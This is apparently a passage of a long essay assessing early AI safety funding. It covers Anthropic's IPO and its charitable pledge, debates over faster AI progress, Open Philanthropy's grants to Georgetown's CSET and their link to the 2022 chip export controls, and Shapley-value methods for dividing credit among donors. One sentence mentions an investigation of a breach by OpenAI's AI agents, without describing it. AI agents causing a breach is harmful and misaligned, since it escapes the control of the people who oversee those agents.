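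Anthropic has made the industry more competitive. It listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. OpenAI was worth $852 billion in May, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Each company now has a strong rival that can take its customers and staff if it slows down. But Anthropic may not have caused most of the competitive pressure, since Google, Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies were also spending heavily.

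The listing could also pay for a lot of safety work. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, worth about $75 billion at the listing price. If the charities spent 5% of that value each year and a tenth of the spending went to AI safety, the field would receive $375 million a year, about two-thirds of what its main donors gave in 2025. The spending rate and the share going to safety are both guesses, and the estimate excludes gifts from Anthropic's founders, who have promised to give away 80% of their own shares.

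Berger, who now runs Coefficient Giving, expects wealth from AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI also goes public. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, warns that independent checks on AI companies would then depend on how much investors think those companies are worth. Redwood Research, for example, helped investigate a breach by OpenAI's AI agents and relies on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Donors might find it awkward to pay for investigations that could reduce the value of their own shares, and they would have less to give after a crash.

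### Is faster progress bad?

Some of the disagreement about these grants and investments is factual. People differ on whether OpenAI could have replaced $30 million, how much sooner DeepMind and Anthropic started because of safety-minded backers, and whether other companies would have adopted safety policies without Anthropic's example. Better records could settle part of this. For instance, Open Philanthropy and OpenAI could publish their 2017 correspondence.

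But people who agree on the speed-up can still disagree about whether the grant was good. In the discussion of Remmelt's question, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt called the OpenAI grant quite likely the best that Open Philanthropy had made, because it bought influence cheaply through a board seat. Nick Laing objected that even a 0.001% contribution to the race could make the grant harmful. Greenblatt answered that he would happily accept AI arriving 0.001% sooner if OpenAI became 5% more focused on alignment, though he thought the real speed-up was much larger. Laing conceded the point but guessed that a 0.1% speed-up would do more harm than the extra focus would do good.

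If transformative AI takes fifteen years to build, 0.001% of that time is just over an hour and 0.1% is five and a half days. A gain of one or two months across the whole field would be about 1%, well above Laing's limit. The 5% gain in focus was also only an illustration, and the record of the board seat gives little reason to assume it happened.

Greenblatt thought people mattered far more than money. He estimated that OpenAI staff motivated by effective altruism had brought powerful AI six months to three years closer. He did not blame the grant for most of this, because most of those staff would have joined OpenAI anyway. Laing replied that a speed-up of that size made the grant look even worse. Greenblatt defended the grant even though he thought the speed-up was larger than many critics do.

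Paul Christiano has argued that there is reason to worry less about early speed. If researchers hold back while computers keep getting cheaper, somebody can later use all that computing power at once, and progress may then be sudden. Earlier progress leaves less computing power unused and lets safety researchers study real systems while they are still weak. Critics reply that progress since 2022 has been very fast anyway, and that a company's early success attracts money that speeds up the later stages too. The disagreement is also moral, because someone who gives great weight to people now dying of diseases that AI might help cure will accept more risk for speed than someone who thinks mainly about future generations.

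A speed-up in AI reduces the total amount of safety work by an amount that depends on what makes safety spending grow. Suppose AI reaches every milestone one month sooner. If safety spending grows over time regardless of AI's progress, the field loses a month at the end, when spending is highest. At the rate donors plan for 2026, that month is worth about $150 million, five times the OpenAI grant. If safety spending instead grows in response to AI's progress, the increases also come a month sooner, and the field loses only a month at the beginning, worth less than $1 million at the 2017 rate.

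Donor spending fits the second pattern better, because it grew fastest after ChatGPT made the risks easier to imagine, but laws fit the first. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force more than three years later. In that time, OpenAI went from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The claim of harm is therefore strongest for AI governance, where faster progress gives institutions less time to act and more money can't easily make up for the lost time.

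## Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, founded in 2019

In January 2019, Open Philanthropy promised Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank that advises officials on technology and national security. Open Philanthropy hoped the grant, its largest early one, would help governments keep up with AI. CSET's researchers worked out which foreign machines China needed to make advanced AI chips. Several of their colleagues then joined the White House, and in October 2022 the United States restricted China's access to the machines and the chips. The grant's value depends largely on how much CSET contributed to that decision and whether the decision made the world safer.

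### Why Open Philanthropy paid for advice

Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), written by Luke Muehlhauser, who also handled the CSET grant, opens with a success by older foundations. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a study of what might happen to its nuclear weapons. Carnegie's president arranged a meeting where Ash Carter, who co-wrote the study, presented its findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The senators introduced a law that year that Carter helped write. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 nuclear warheads.

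With AI, nobody knew what such a law should contain. Muehlhauser's name for his doubts about regulation and faster AI progress was "sign uncertainty", since either might do good or harm. Strict rules in America and Europe, for example, might favour AI developers in countries with lower safety standards. He used two imaginary grants of $1 million to show why this matters:

- **A grant that can only fail or succeed.** It has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or $25,000 a unit.
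- **A grant that can also backfire.** It has the same 40% chance of success, but a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected value is 40 − 20 = 20 units, or $50,000 a unit.

A hits-based funder can therefore tolerate many grants that achieve nothing, but far fewer that do damage. Many of the 37 grants Muehlhauser listed as at least partly for AI governance funded training, better advice for governments, or research on which goals were worth pursuing.

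Advice can be valuable even when a funder doesn't know which policies are good. Suppose a policy is equally likely to do 100 units of good or 100 units of harm. Campaigning for it has an expected benefit of zero. But if advisers judge correctly 70% of the time whether it is good or harmful, and officials adopt it only when advised to, the expected benefit is 0.5 × 0.7 × 100 − 0.5 × 0.3 × 100 = 20 units. The benefit disappears if the advisers' influence makes officials just as likely to adopt the policy when it is harmful as when it is good.

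Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* makes a similar case for the grant. Open Philanthropy expected demands for government action to grow as AI improved, and thought the results would depend on details that nobody could foresee in 2019. It also thought national security officials cared too much about technological superiority. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, had argued in *Technology Roulette* that superiority does not prevent accidents or arms races. Open Philanthropy feared that pursuing superiority single-mindedly could make both much more likely, and hoped CSET would make officials more cautious.

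Open Philanthropy funded CSET largely because of its founding director, Jason Matheny, who had worked at FHI and then run IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. Open Philanthropy checked his reputation with defence and intelligence leaders and concluded that they respected him. It also believed he shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for a given cost. His team included William Hannas, who had been the CIA's main analyst of publicly available information about Chinese science, and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy.

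Open Philanthropy listed four reservations: it might be too early to give useful advice, CSET might prompt premature regulation, the centre depended heavily on Matheny, and any new organisation would meet unexpected problems. It did not list the risk that CSET's work would intensify competition with China, which became the main objection to the centre.

In 2019 Open Philanthropy wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. It added $8 million in January 2021, and he left for the White House that March. Five months later Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $38.9 million over three years. Dewey Murdick, formerly the head of data science, was by then in charge. The three grants came to $101.9 million. Murdick told The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, that the first grant had been "basically a risk" and the new money was a validation.

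### Reports, data and people

By the time of the 2021 increase, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports. Because its main grant was not tied to particular projects, researchers could choose their own subjects and spend a long time on them. Many of them could read Chinese, and CSET translated Chinese policy documents that few American officials could have read otherwise.

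In a 2025 report typical of its later work, CSET examined nearly 3,000 contract awards to find out which companies were selling AI to China's armed forces, and found newer private firms alongside the traditional state-owned contractors. According to its annual report (CSET 2026), the center gave congressional investigators material for their oversight of chip exports to China. Its free data tools include a map of the world's scientific research and an explorer of the chip supply chain. Toner testified to a House committee about trade secrets in AI in 2025 and to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026.

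Only a small part of this work concerns the dangers of advanced AI. CSET also has teams for biotechnology, the workforce and Chinese technology transfer. But it has recently moved closer to Open Philanthropy's original concern. In summer 2025 it held a private workshop on AI that automates AI research, a subject that companies discuss constantly but officials rarely discussed at the time.

CSET's staff may have mattered more than its reports. The table lists five people who later worked on technology or security for the American government.

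| Name | Role at CSET | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Founding director | White House posts on technology and national security, 2021–2022; head of the RAND Corporation from July 2022 |
| Tarun Chhabra | Senior fellow | Led technology policy on the National Security Council staff; later joined Anthropic |
| Saif Khan | Research fellow, chip supply chains | National Security Council staff; then adviser to the commerce secretary |
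| Ben Buchanan | Faculty fellow, cybersecurity | White House adviser on AI |
| Michael Sulmeyer | Senior fellow, cybersecurity | Assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy |

Matheny held White House posts on the National Security Council staff and in the Office of Science and Technology Policy at the same time. Like FHI's alumni, most of these people already had strong careers. Matheny had been a senior intelligence official, and Sulmeyer had worked at the Pentagon. CSET gave them time to study AI and a place to meet while they were out of government, but the new administration would probably have hired most of them anyway. Khan is the most likely exception, because his chip research at CSET is what made him useful to officials.

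### What the United States restricted in October 2022

Export controls are rules that forbid selling certain goods abroad or require a license to do so. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department issued the broadest such controls in decades, according to *A Seismic Shift*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. They aimed to stop China from buying the best AI chips, building supercomputers and making its own advanced chips. The government said it was concerned about their military use. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, CSIS adds that the controls are really about AI, because training a leading model takes so many chips (about 25,000 for GPT-4).

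A chip needed an export licence if it met two thresholds. The first was a score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, a standard AI chip at the time, does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score was 312 × 16 = 4,992. The second threshold was exchanging 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips, which the A100 just reached. Link speed matters because large models need thousands of chips working together. The rule also covered chips made outside America with American technology, so a Chinese company could not simply order them from Taiwan.

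American companies needed licences to sell equipment to Chinese factories capable of making advanced processors or memory. Processors counted as advanced from the 14 or 16 nanometre generation onward, with smaller numbers meaning more closely packed circuits. Americans also needed a licence to help run these factories, and many engineers stopped work in China within days.

Controls on chipmaking machines have a longer-lasting effect than controls on chips, because a factory equipped with those machines can make millions of chips, while a smuggled chip adds only a little computing power.

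### From CSET's research to the rule

In *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, Khan (2019) identified photolithography, the use of light to print circuits onto silicon, as the weak point in China's chip industry. Only the Dutch company ASML made the most advanced machines, which cost more than $100 million each, and only ASML and Japan's Nikon made the next most advanced kind. American and Japanese companies dominated the other essential equipment. Khan proposed that the American, Dutch and Japanese governments together deny China the advanced lithography machines, and he expected China to need more than ten years to build competitive ones.

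He developed the case with Carrick Flynn, who had helped run FHI. Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, argued that China could not keep advanced chip factories running without the equipment, however much its government spent. A companion report, CSET's *AI Chips*, explained to officials why ordinary processors were a poor substitute for specialised ones. In January 2021 CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* recommended export controls on the "chokepoints", the inputs only America and its allies could supply.

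The following table separates what the public record shows from what it only suggests.

| Link in the chain | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's money started CSET | Its own grant page | Documented |
| CSET researchers proposed controls on chipmaking machines | Reports from 2019 to 2021 | Documented |
| People from CSET joined the White House before the rule | Public appointments | Documented |
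| These people helped to shape the rule | Chhabra and Khan held jobs that covered the subject | Inferred, but likely |
| They relied on CSET's research | The rule targets equipment that the research identified | Inferred |
| Without CSET, the controls would have come later or been weaker | No direct evidence | Inferred, and uncertain |

Matheny had moved to RAND three months before the rule came out, so his link to it is weaker than it first appears. Work on the rule had begun while he was in the White House, but no published document shows what he contributed.

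The rule also differed from Khan's proposal in two ways. Khan wanted China to remain dependent on imported chips, but the rule cut off the best of those imports as well. He also wanted the United States to act together with the Netherlands and Japan, but it acted alone until both allies restricted equipment sales in 2023.

Other people had reached similar conclusions without CSET's help. The first Trump administration had pressed the Dutch government to block sales of ASML's best machines to China before Khan's brief appeared. In 2020 it cut Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, off from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended controls on chipmaking equipment, preferably with the Dutch and Japanese, in its interim report of November 2019 (Abdelhady 2020, *National Security Commission on AI Recommends Export Controls on Semiconductor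 Hardware*). That was a month before Khan published, though Matheny sat on the commission and may have carried ideas between the two. Another think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), also urged tighter equipment controls with allies. Open Philanthropy had funded some of CNAS's other work, so CNAS's influence was not wholly separate from its grants either.

More senior officials made the political decision. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead of China in key technologies was no longer enough and that America needed as large a lead as possible. Analysts had found that summer that a Chinese factory was already making a 7-nanometre chip, which added urgency.

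Some controls on chips would therefore almost certainly have come without CSET. Its most likely contribution was to make them better targeted and perhaps somewhat earlier, because officials had a detailed map of the supply chain ready when they decided to act. Coefficient Giving does not publicly claim that CSET had this effect. In its 2025 list of successes, it credits CSET with data on AI investment, chips and governance but does not mention the controls. A funder might leave them out because they are controversial, so the omission is weak evidence about CSET's influence.

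### Loopholes and reversals

Nvidia got around the first rule within weeks. Its A800 chip calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged only 400 gigabytes a second with other chips, so it fell below the rule's threshold for link speed and needed no licence. According to CSIS (2025), the Commerce Department judged that such chips were nearly as good as the restricted ones for training AI. In October 2023 it dropped that threshold and extended the controls to many more chips and machines, and it tightened them again in December 2024 and January 2025.

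Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored only about 2,400 on the speed test but had fast memory that made it good at running finished models. IFP's *The H20 Problem* reports that the government told Nvidia in April 2025 that these exports broke the limits on supercomputers. That summer it let sales resume. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was necessary to get China to ship essential materials again, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. In December 2025 the Trump administration also allowed sales of the H200 in return for 25% of the revenue, according to Preface's *Executive Briefing*. The H200 scores more than three times the original limit. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling three million of them in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than its own factories could produce until at least 2028.

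Enforcement has also been poor. Huawei obtained chips from TSMC through intermediaries despite the ban. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that Huawei got about three million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, which together have roughly as much power as a million Nvidia H100s. In May 2026, CNAS (2026) was still calling for a way to verify where exported chips end up and for stronger controls on memory.

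Renting computing power is easier than smuggling chips. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence* noted that the original rules did not stop Chinese companies from training AI on rented computers, inside or outside China. By October 2026, the Russian technology site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that China's rented foreign capacity had reached the equivalent of a million H100s that year and would reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

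### The gap in computing power

Even so, China is far behind in making chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's output, and that each would be about a seventh as powerful as Nvidia's B300. Huawei's chips would provide roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power in total as Nvidia's. They attributed the gap mainly to a lack of advanced lithography machines and did not expect Chinese versions until after 2030. Memory is an even tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-speed memory for its chips as Huawei in 2026, though the gap should shrink to 11 times by 2028.

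In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), the research group's Cottier and Bye compared one of China's largest AI data centres with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They studied satellite pictures of Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, and estimated how much electricity its computers could use from the type, number and size of the cooling units. They combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were inside. They estimated that Horinger has about 113,000 chips, with the combined computing power of 81,000 H100s. This is about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, though the uncertainty about Horinger alone allows anything from 3% to 12%.

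The contrast overstates how short of computing power Chinese developers are. They reportedly rent the equivalent of a million H100s abroad, about twelve times Horinger's computing power. China also has plenty of buildings and electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts its total data centre capacity at 24 gigawatts against America's 56, a much smaller gap than the one in chips. Huawei appears unable to meet demand at home. In September it shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

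Khan's forecasts have had mixed results. So far he has been right that China would not soon build competitive lithography machines. He also thought that, without foreign equipment, Chinese factories would eventually be unable to make chips more advanced than 90 nanometres. They now make chips in the 5 to 7 nanometre range, but this does not fairly test his forecast, because China had bought many advanced machines before the controls and kept buying some afterwards.

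The best Chinese models are only some months behind the leading American ones, so the controls have certainly not kept Chinese AI weak. But a shortage of chips limits how many large experiments a company can run and how many customers it can serve, and this may matter more as AI takes over more research. Some of the gap in computing power would exist anyway, since Nvidia and TSMC were well ahead before 2022. But without the controls, Chinese companies could have filled their data centres with Nvidia's best chips, so the controls probably account for much of the gap.

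Most of these estimates come from organisations that Open Philanthropy has funded, including Epoch AI, CNAS, CSIS and RAND, which Matheny runs. This doesn't make their figures wrong, and Cottier and Bye publish their calculations. But few careful assessments are independent of the donor that paid for the research behind the controls.

### Did the work feed rivalry with China?

Many critics of the controls think they backfired. An analysis republished by The Republic of Agora (2024) argues that broad, unilateral restrictions "turbocharged" China's efforts to replace American equipment and deprived American toolmakers of customers and research money. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* connects the shortage to China's efficient open models and its growing use of Chinese chips. Khan himself had warned in 2019 of lost revenue and retaliation, and he told China Tech Threat,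 a group that campaigns on Chinese technology, that controls needed careful targeting. China retaliated by restricting exports of materials that American manufacturers needed.

But China had been trying to make its own chips long before 2022. Khan and Flynn noted in 2020 that its government was already spending tens of billions of dollars on factories. The controls gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy from these factories, but also took away equipment the factories needed to improve. Somala and Bye estimate that the second effect will be larger until at least 2030.

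For AI safety, the more serious objection is that the controls may have made both countries hurry. In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Cambridge centres warned that merely talking about AI as a race could make cooperation harder and encourage developers to neglect safety. Open Philanthropy feared much the same in 2019. CSET was supposed to correct Washington's preoccupation with superiority, but its best-known research served that preoccupation. Khan's first brief on chips had "competitive advantage" in its title, and American officials used the controls to seek the widest possible lead.

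The strongest argument for the controls is that a lead gives American companies room to slow down when a model looks dangerous. They have used little of that room so far. They regularly cite Chinese competition as a reason to move faster, and Nvidia's rivals and customers are building at record speed. Control over chips could still be valuable if governments ever agree to limit the most dangerous AI projects, because they will need to know who has the chips, and a few suppliers are much easier to monitor than thousands of software developers.

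There is also some evidence that the controls did not end cooperation. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These were small steps, and nobody can say whether the two governments would have gone further without the dispute over chips.

### One donor's influence in Washington

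Open Philanthropy's spending on AI policy extended well beyond CSET. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that it financed a programme placing AI fellows in congressional offices and government agencies. Two months later he reported that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year and had helped to draft Biden's executive order on AI. Critics worried that one wealthy couple's charity was paying for the research, the advisers who read it and the people who went on to write the rules. Some also thought its interest in distant catastrophes benefited large AI companies by drawing attention away from existing harms.

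The last charge does not fit CSET well. The chip controls cost Nvidia billions of dollars in sales, and much of CSET's research is about present uses of AI. The concern about a single donor is harder to dismiss. CSET's researchers could disagree with Open Philanthropy, but they depended on it for most of their budget, and no vote or public appointment gave Open Philanthropy a say in American export policy.

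Defenders reply that officials had few better sources of advice. The companies that understood chips best also sold them to China, and government agencies lacked people who could assess their claims. CSET's *Funding Policy* says it sets its own research agenda and provides analysis without advocating policies, although its researchers may judge which actions would improve security. In practice there is little difference between the two, since its 2021 brief recommended that governments apply export controls. But CSET published its evidence, and chip companies and other researchers challenged it.

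Coefficient Giving has since accepted part of the criticism. In 2025 it wrote that donors affect a policy group's standing and influence, and that many of its best grantees wanted no single donor to supply most of their money. CSET relied on one donor for most of its money in its early years, and has had to find others. Open Philanthropy's last large grant was due to run until 2025, and it is not listed among that year's donors. The largest donors that year were Craig Falls and Google.org, which each gave at least $1 million. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the Hewlett Foundation each gave at least $100,000. Hewlett had also given $275,000 in 2024. Open Philanthropy is still the only donor whose total gifts exceed $10 million.

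Having more donors does not necessarily make CSET more independent. Apple, Nvidia and the defence contractor Leidos gave small sums in 2025, and all three have an interest in the policies CSET studies. In October 2025 CSET also appointed an advisory board that includes Alan Estevez, who ran the export control agency when it issued the 2022 rule.

Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, replaced Murdick on an interim basis in September 2025. By July 2026 CSET's *Our Team* page listed her as executive director, with Cara LaPointe as director of analysis and about 50 staff, roughly as many as in 2021. CSET has therefore survived losing its first two directors and, it seems, new money from its main funder.

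The founding grant was probably a hit as a way to give officials better information. For about $11 million a year, it created a large source of expertise on China and chips when Washington had little, and its success depended less on Matheny than Open Philanthropy had feared. The 2021 increase is harder to credit with anything as distinctive, because the main chip research was already finished. If the export controls count as CSET's most important result, though, the grant has the problem Muehlhauser described in 2020: it probably changed something important, but it is still uncertain whether for the better.

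## How to divide credit among several funders

Most of the organisations that early AI safety donors supported had several funders, so each funder can claim the same result as its own. A critic can also tell each funder that it added nothing, because the others would have paid. Both mistakes come from asking what would have happened without each funder, one at a time, and ignoring the earlier answers.

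### Too much credit, or none

Suppose a research centre needs $2 million and two donors give $1 million each. Neither can afford more, and nobody else is willing to give. If either donor had refused, the centre would not exist, so each has a counterfactual impact of one centre. Their impacts add up to two centres, though only one exists.

This way of counting can also lead to bad decisions. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives an example in which Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a project that produces 15 units of benefit, or each can fund a separate project that produces 10. If they choose the joint project, each can claim all 15 units, which looks better than 10, but the total benefit is 15 units instead of 20.

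The opposite error arises when there is more than enough money. Suppose a project needs $3 million. Donor A has $3 million, donors B and C have $1.5 million each, and all three are willing to give. If A withdraws, B and C can fund the project together, and if either B or C withdraws, A can fund it alone. Each donor therefore has a counterfactual impact of zero, although the project could not exist without donors.

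### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, avoids both errors. It imagines the parties arriving one at a time and credits each with whatever its arrival adds. A party's share is its average credit over every possible order of arrival. For party i among n parties, the formula is

share of i = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ].

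The sum covers every group S that does not include i. |S| is the number of parties in the group, and v(S) is the value the group could produce by itself. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i, and the second is the value i adds by joining them.

The three donors can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | Donor who completes the funding |
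|---|---|
| A, B, C | A |
| A, C, B | A |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

A completes the funding in four of the six orders and gets 2/3 of the credit. B and C get 1/6 each. A has twice as much money as B but gets four times the credit, because A can pay for the project alone.

Suppose the project also needs a particular founder. There are now 24 orders, and the project starts as soon as the founder and enough money are both present. The founder is the last one needed in 14 orders, A in six, and B and C in two each. The founder therefore gets 7/12 of the credit, A gets 3/12, and B and C get 1/12 each. More than half the credit that the first calculation gave to the donors now goes to the founder.

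The answer also depends on who counts as a separate party. If B and C pooled their money in one fund, the fund could pay for the project alone, just as A can. If we again leave out the founder, the fund and A would each get half the credit, so pooling would raise B and C's combined share from 1/3 to 1/2. This matters in practice because MIRI lists Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he finances, as two contributors.

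Sempere recommends the Shapley value because it has properties that a fair division should have. The shares add up to the total, parties that contribute equally get equal shares, and a party that never adds anything gets nothing. Nobody gains credit by waiting for others to give first. Alice and Bob would also be right to choose the separate projects, since each would get 10 units of credit for a separate project and 7.5 for the joint one.

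### Choosing a grant and judging a record

The philosopher Toby Ord, then at FHI, replied that the method can mislead a donor deciding what to do next. Suppose Bob has already given his $1,000 to the joint project and cannot get it back. Alice can complete that project and produce 15 units, or fund her own and produce 10 while Bob's money achieves nothing. A simple Shapley calculation still gives her only 7.5 units for the joint project, so she would wrongly choose her own. Ord suggested treating other people's firm commitments as fixed and dividing credit only among those who have not yet decided.

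Manheim, in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, answered that a large funder that gives every year can treat few decisions as fixed, because other donors watch it and adjust. In his example, three teams are developing a vaccine, each with an independent 50% chance of success. A team makes the difference only if it succeeds and the other two fail, which has a probability of 12.5%. Added across the three teams, that comes to 37.5%, but the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5%. A funder who used the sum to value the programme would undervalue it by more than half.

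In the discussion that followed, a critic showed how the Shapley value can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose a vaccine is worth $8 million and each team trying to develop it costs $2 million. If two teams are already at work, a third raises the chance of success by 12.5 percentage points, to 87.5%. That increase is worth $1 million, which is less than the team costs. But the third team's Shapley share is a third of 87.5% of $8 million, or about $2.3 million, which seems to justify the expense.

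Counterfactual impact is therefore better for judging whether Open Philanthropy should have made a particular grant, given what other donors were likely to do. The Shapley value is better for adding up what several donors achieved together. Both require estimating what would have happened with different combinations of donors.

### First money and later money

Early donors often argue that the first gifts to an organisation matter most. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) tries to quantify this. Manifund is a platform that lets selected individuals, called regrantors, give away other people's money. In 2023 its regrantors gave $143,000 to Timaeus, a small group planning a six-month research project. Three years later Timaeus merged into Resolution, a new alignment organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund credited Timaeus with a fifth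 of that, or $32 million, a 53-fold return on the roughly $600,000 that Timaeus had raised in 2023. Manifund calculated that the regrantors' $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million if it had been an investment in a start-up, more than the $5.2 million they had given away in total.

The calculation leaves out dilution, which shrinks early investors' stakes when a company sells more shares. If the donors of 2024, 2025 and 2026 had each received a fifth of the credit, the first donors' stake would have shrunk to 51% of its original size (0.8^3). It would be worth $3.9 million, which no longer covers the whole budget. A more basic problem is that the $160 million is a cost, and nobody knows yet what Resolution will achieve with it. Manifund also chose the example because it had turned out well.

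Cambridge is a better test, because the later money has had ten years to produce something. CSER's first donors paid for the kind of fundraising that led to the Leverhulme grant. Suppose they gave £500,000, the bid would have been impossible without them, and £3 million of Leverhulme's money went to AI safety. If every pound spent was equally useful, the first donors have a counterfactual impact of £3.5 million and Leverhulme has one of £3 million. Together they would claim £6.5 million for £3.5 million of work. The Shapley value assigns £2 million to the first donors and £1.5 million to Leverhulme. The first donors are credited with four times what they gave because Leverhulme would otherwise have spent its money on an unrelated subject.

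A funder can also earn credit by finding the founder. Alexander Berger writes in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that for many of its best grants, staff first had to recruit a founder or in effect create the organisation. In the example with A, B and C, such a funder would deserve part of the founder's 7/12 as well as its share for providing money.

A grant may attract other donors by showing that a careful funder approves. MIRI used Open Philanthropy's first grant this way when it appealed for donations in 2016, although it told supporters that the grant was "not a full endorsement".

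### When a large funder joins small ones

A large grant can also drive other donors away. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* describes two donors who are each willing to meet a charity's whole need. If either learns that the other will pay, that donor does best to give nothing, so both have a reason to hide their plans. GiveWell proposed "splitting", in which a large funder pays only what it considers its fair share. The economist S. Nageeb Ali told Open Philanthropy (2016) that splitting was defensible, partly because it did not require talks with every small donor. Hoffman, in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, objected that splitting treated other donors as opponents before they had done anything wrong, and that a fair share should reflect how much larger Good Ventures was. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to MIRI, which covered about half of its budget,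 looks like splitting.

MIRI's fundraisers offer a rough test of whether Open Philanthropy displaced other donors. The summer 2015 fundraiser, held before Open Philanthropy funded MIRI, raised $631,957 from 263 donors (Soares 2015). MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) gives $2.5 million for the 2017 fundraiser, $947,000 for 2018 and $601,000 for 2019. The 2017 fundraiser raised the most of the four, even though Open Philanthropy had just given MIRI $3.75 million. This is some evidence that the grant did not immediately drive other donors away, although high cryptocurrency prices helped that year's total.

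The later decline fits displacement better. MIRI thought some donors might see less need for their money now that its budget was much larger. But it also blamed lower cryptocurrency prices, a change in American tax law and its own secrecy, and its totals depended heavily on one to four large gifts a year. Open Philanthropy may have displaced some small donors, but we can't tell from these figures how many.

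Displacement would matter most if small donors were good at finding the best projects. Sempere imagines 500 possible projects, one large funder that can pay for 250 and ten small funders that can pay for 20 each. The best project is worth 0.99 units, the second 0.99^2, the third 0.99^3 and so on. If everyone picks the best projects still available, the small funders alone would cover the top 200. The large funder supplies 56% of the money, but without it the total benefit would fall by only 12%. Its Shapley share is 41%. (Sempere gives 7.9%, which must be an error, because the orders in which the large funder comes first are enough to give it more than that.)

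Open Philanthropy's early position was often stronger than this, because no group of small donors was ready to pay for CHAI or CSET. The model fits the present field better. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) reports that Longview Philanthropy, the second-largest source in 2025, directed about $60 million, less than a sixth as much as Coefficient Giving. A commenter on Manifund's essay recalled reading that some grantmakers at the Survival and Flourishing Fund are less likely to support a project if they expect Coefficient Giving to do so. Manifund calls this "funder chicken", since each funder waits for another to pay. The commenter proposed that the larger funder repay the smaller one. If a small fund quickly gave a project $50,000 and Coefficient Giving later granted $500,000, the first $50,000 of that would go back to the small fund.

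Coefficient Giving also encourages other donors by telling them that each dollar they give can lead Good Ventures to give about one more, because many recipients want Good Ventures to supply less than half of their money. Good Ventures would otherwise have spent its dollar on something else. If that would have been equally useful, an outside donor who claims credit for two dollars of work has added only one dollar's worth.

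### One researcher on several lists

Several funders can claim credit for the same person. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, is a CHAI alumnus and a former Open Philanthropy fellow, and one of his supervisors, Jacob Steinhardt, had an Open Philanthropy grant for hiring students. By 2024 Hendrycks was also a Manifund regrantor. He gave $190,000 to develop WMDP, a set of 3,600 questions that tests AI models' knowledge of how to make dangerous weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Manifund (2026) counts that grant among its successes.

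CHAI, the fellowship and Steinhardt's grant could each be credited with adding Hendrycks to the field. Each has a counterfactual impact of zero if any one of the three would have been enough to keep him in AI safety, and of one researcher if he needed all three. The Shapley value gives each a third of the credit in both cases, and nothing if he would have done the work anyway.

That still leaves out Hendrycks himself. If he counts as a party and any one of the three sources of support would have been enough, he gets 3/4 of the credit and each source gets 1/12. If he needed all three, he and the sources get 1/4 each. An institution therefore deserves less credit for an alumnus who had other ways into the field. It deserves more when jobs are scarce. In another of Sempere's examples, three equally good people apply for one post, and the employer gets 3/4 of the credit for the work. This strengthens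 the case for crediting FHI and CHAI, which created research posts when hardly anyone else did.

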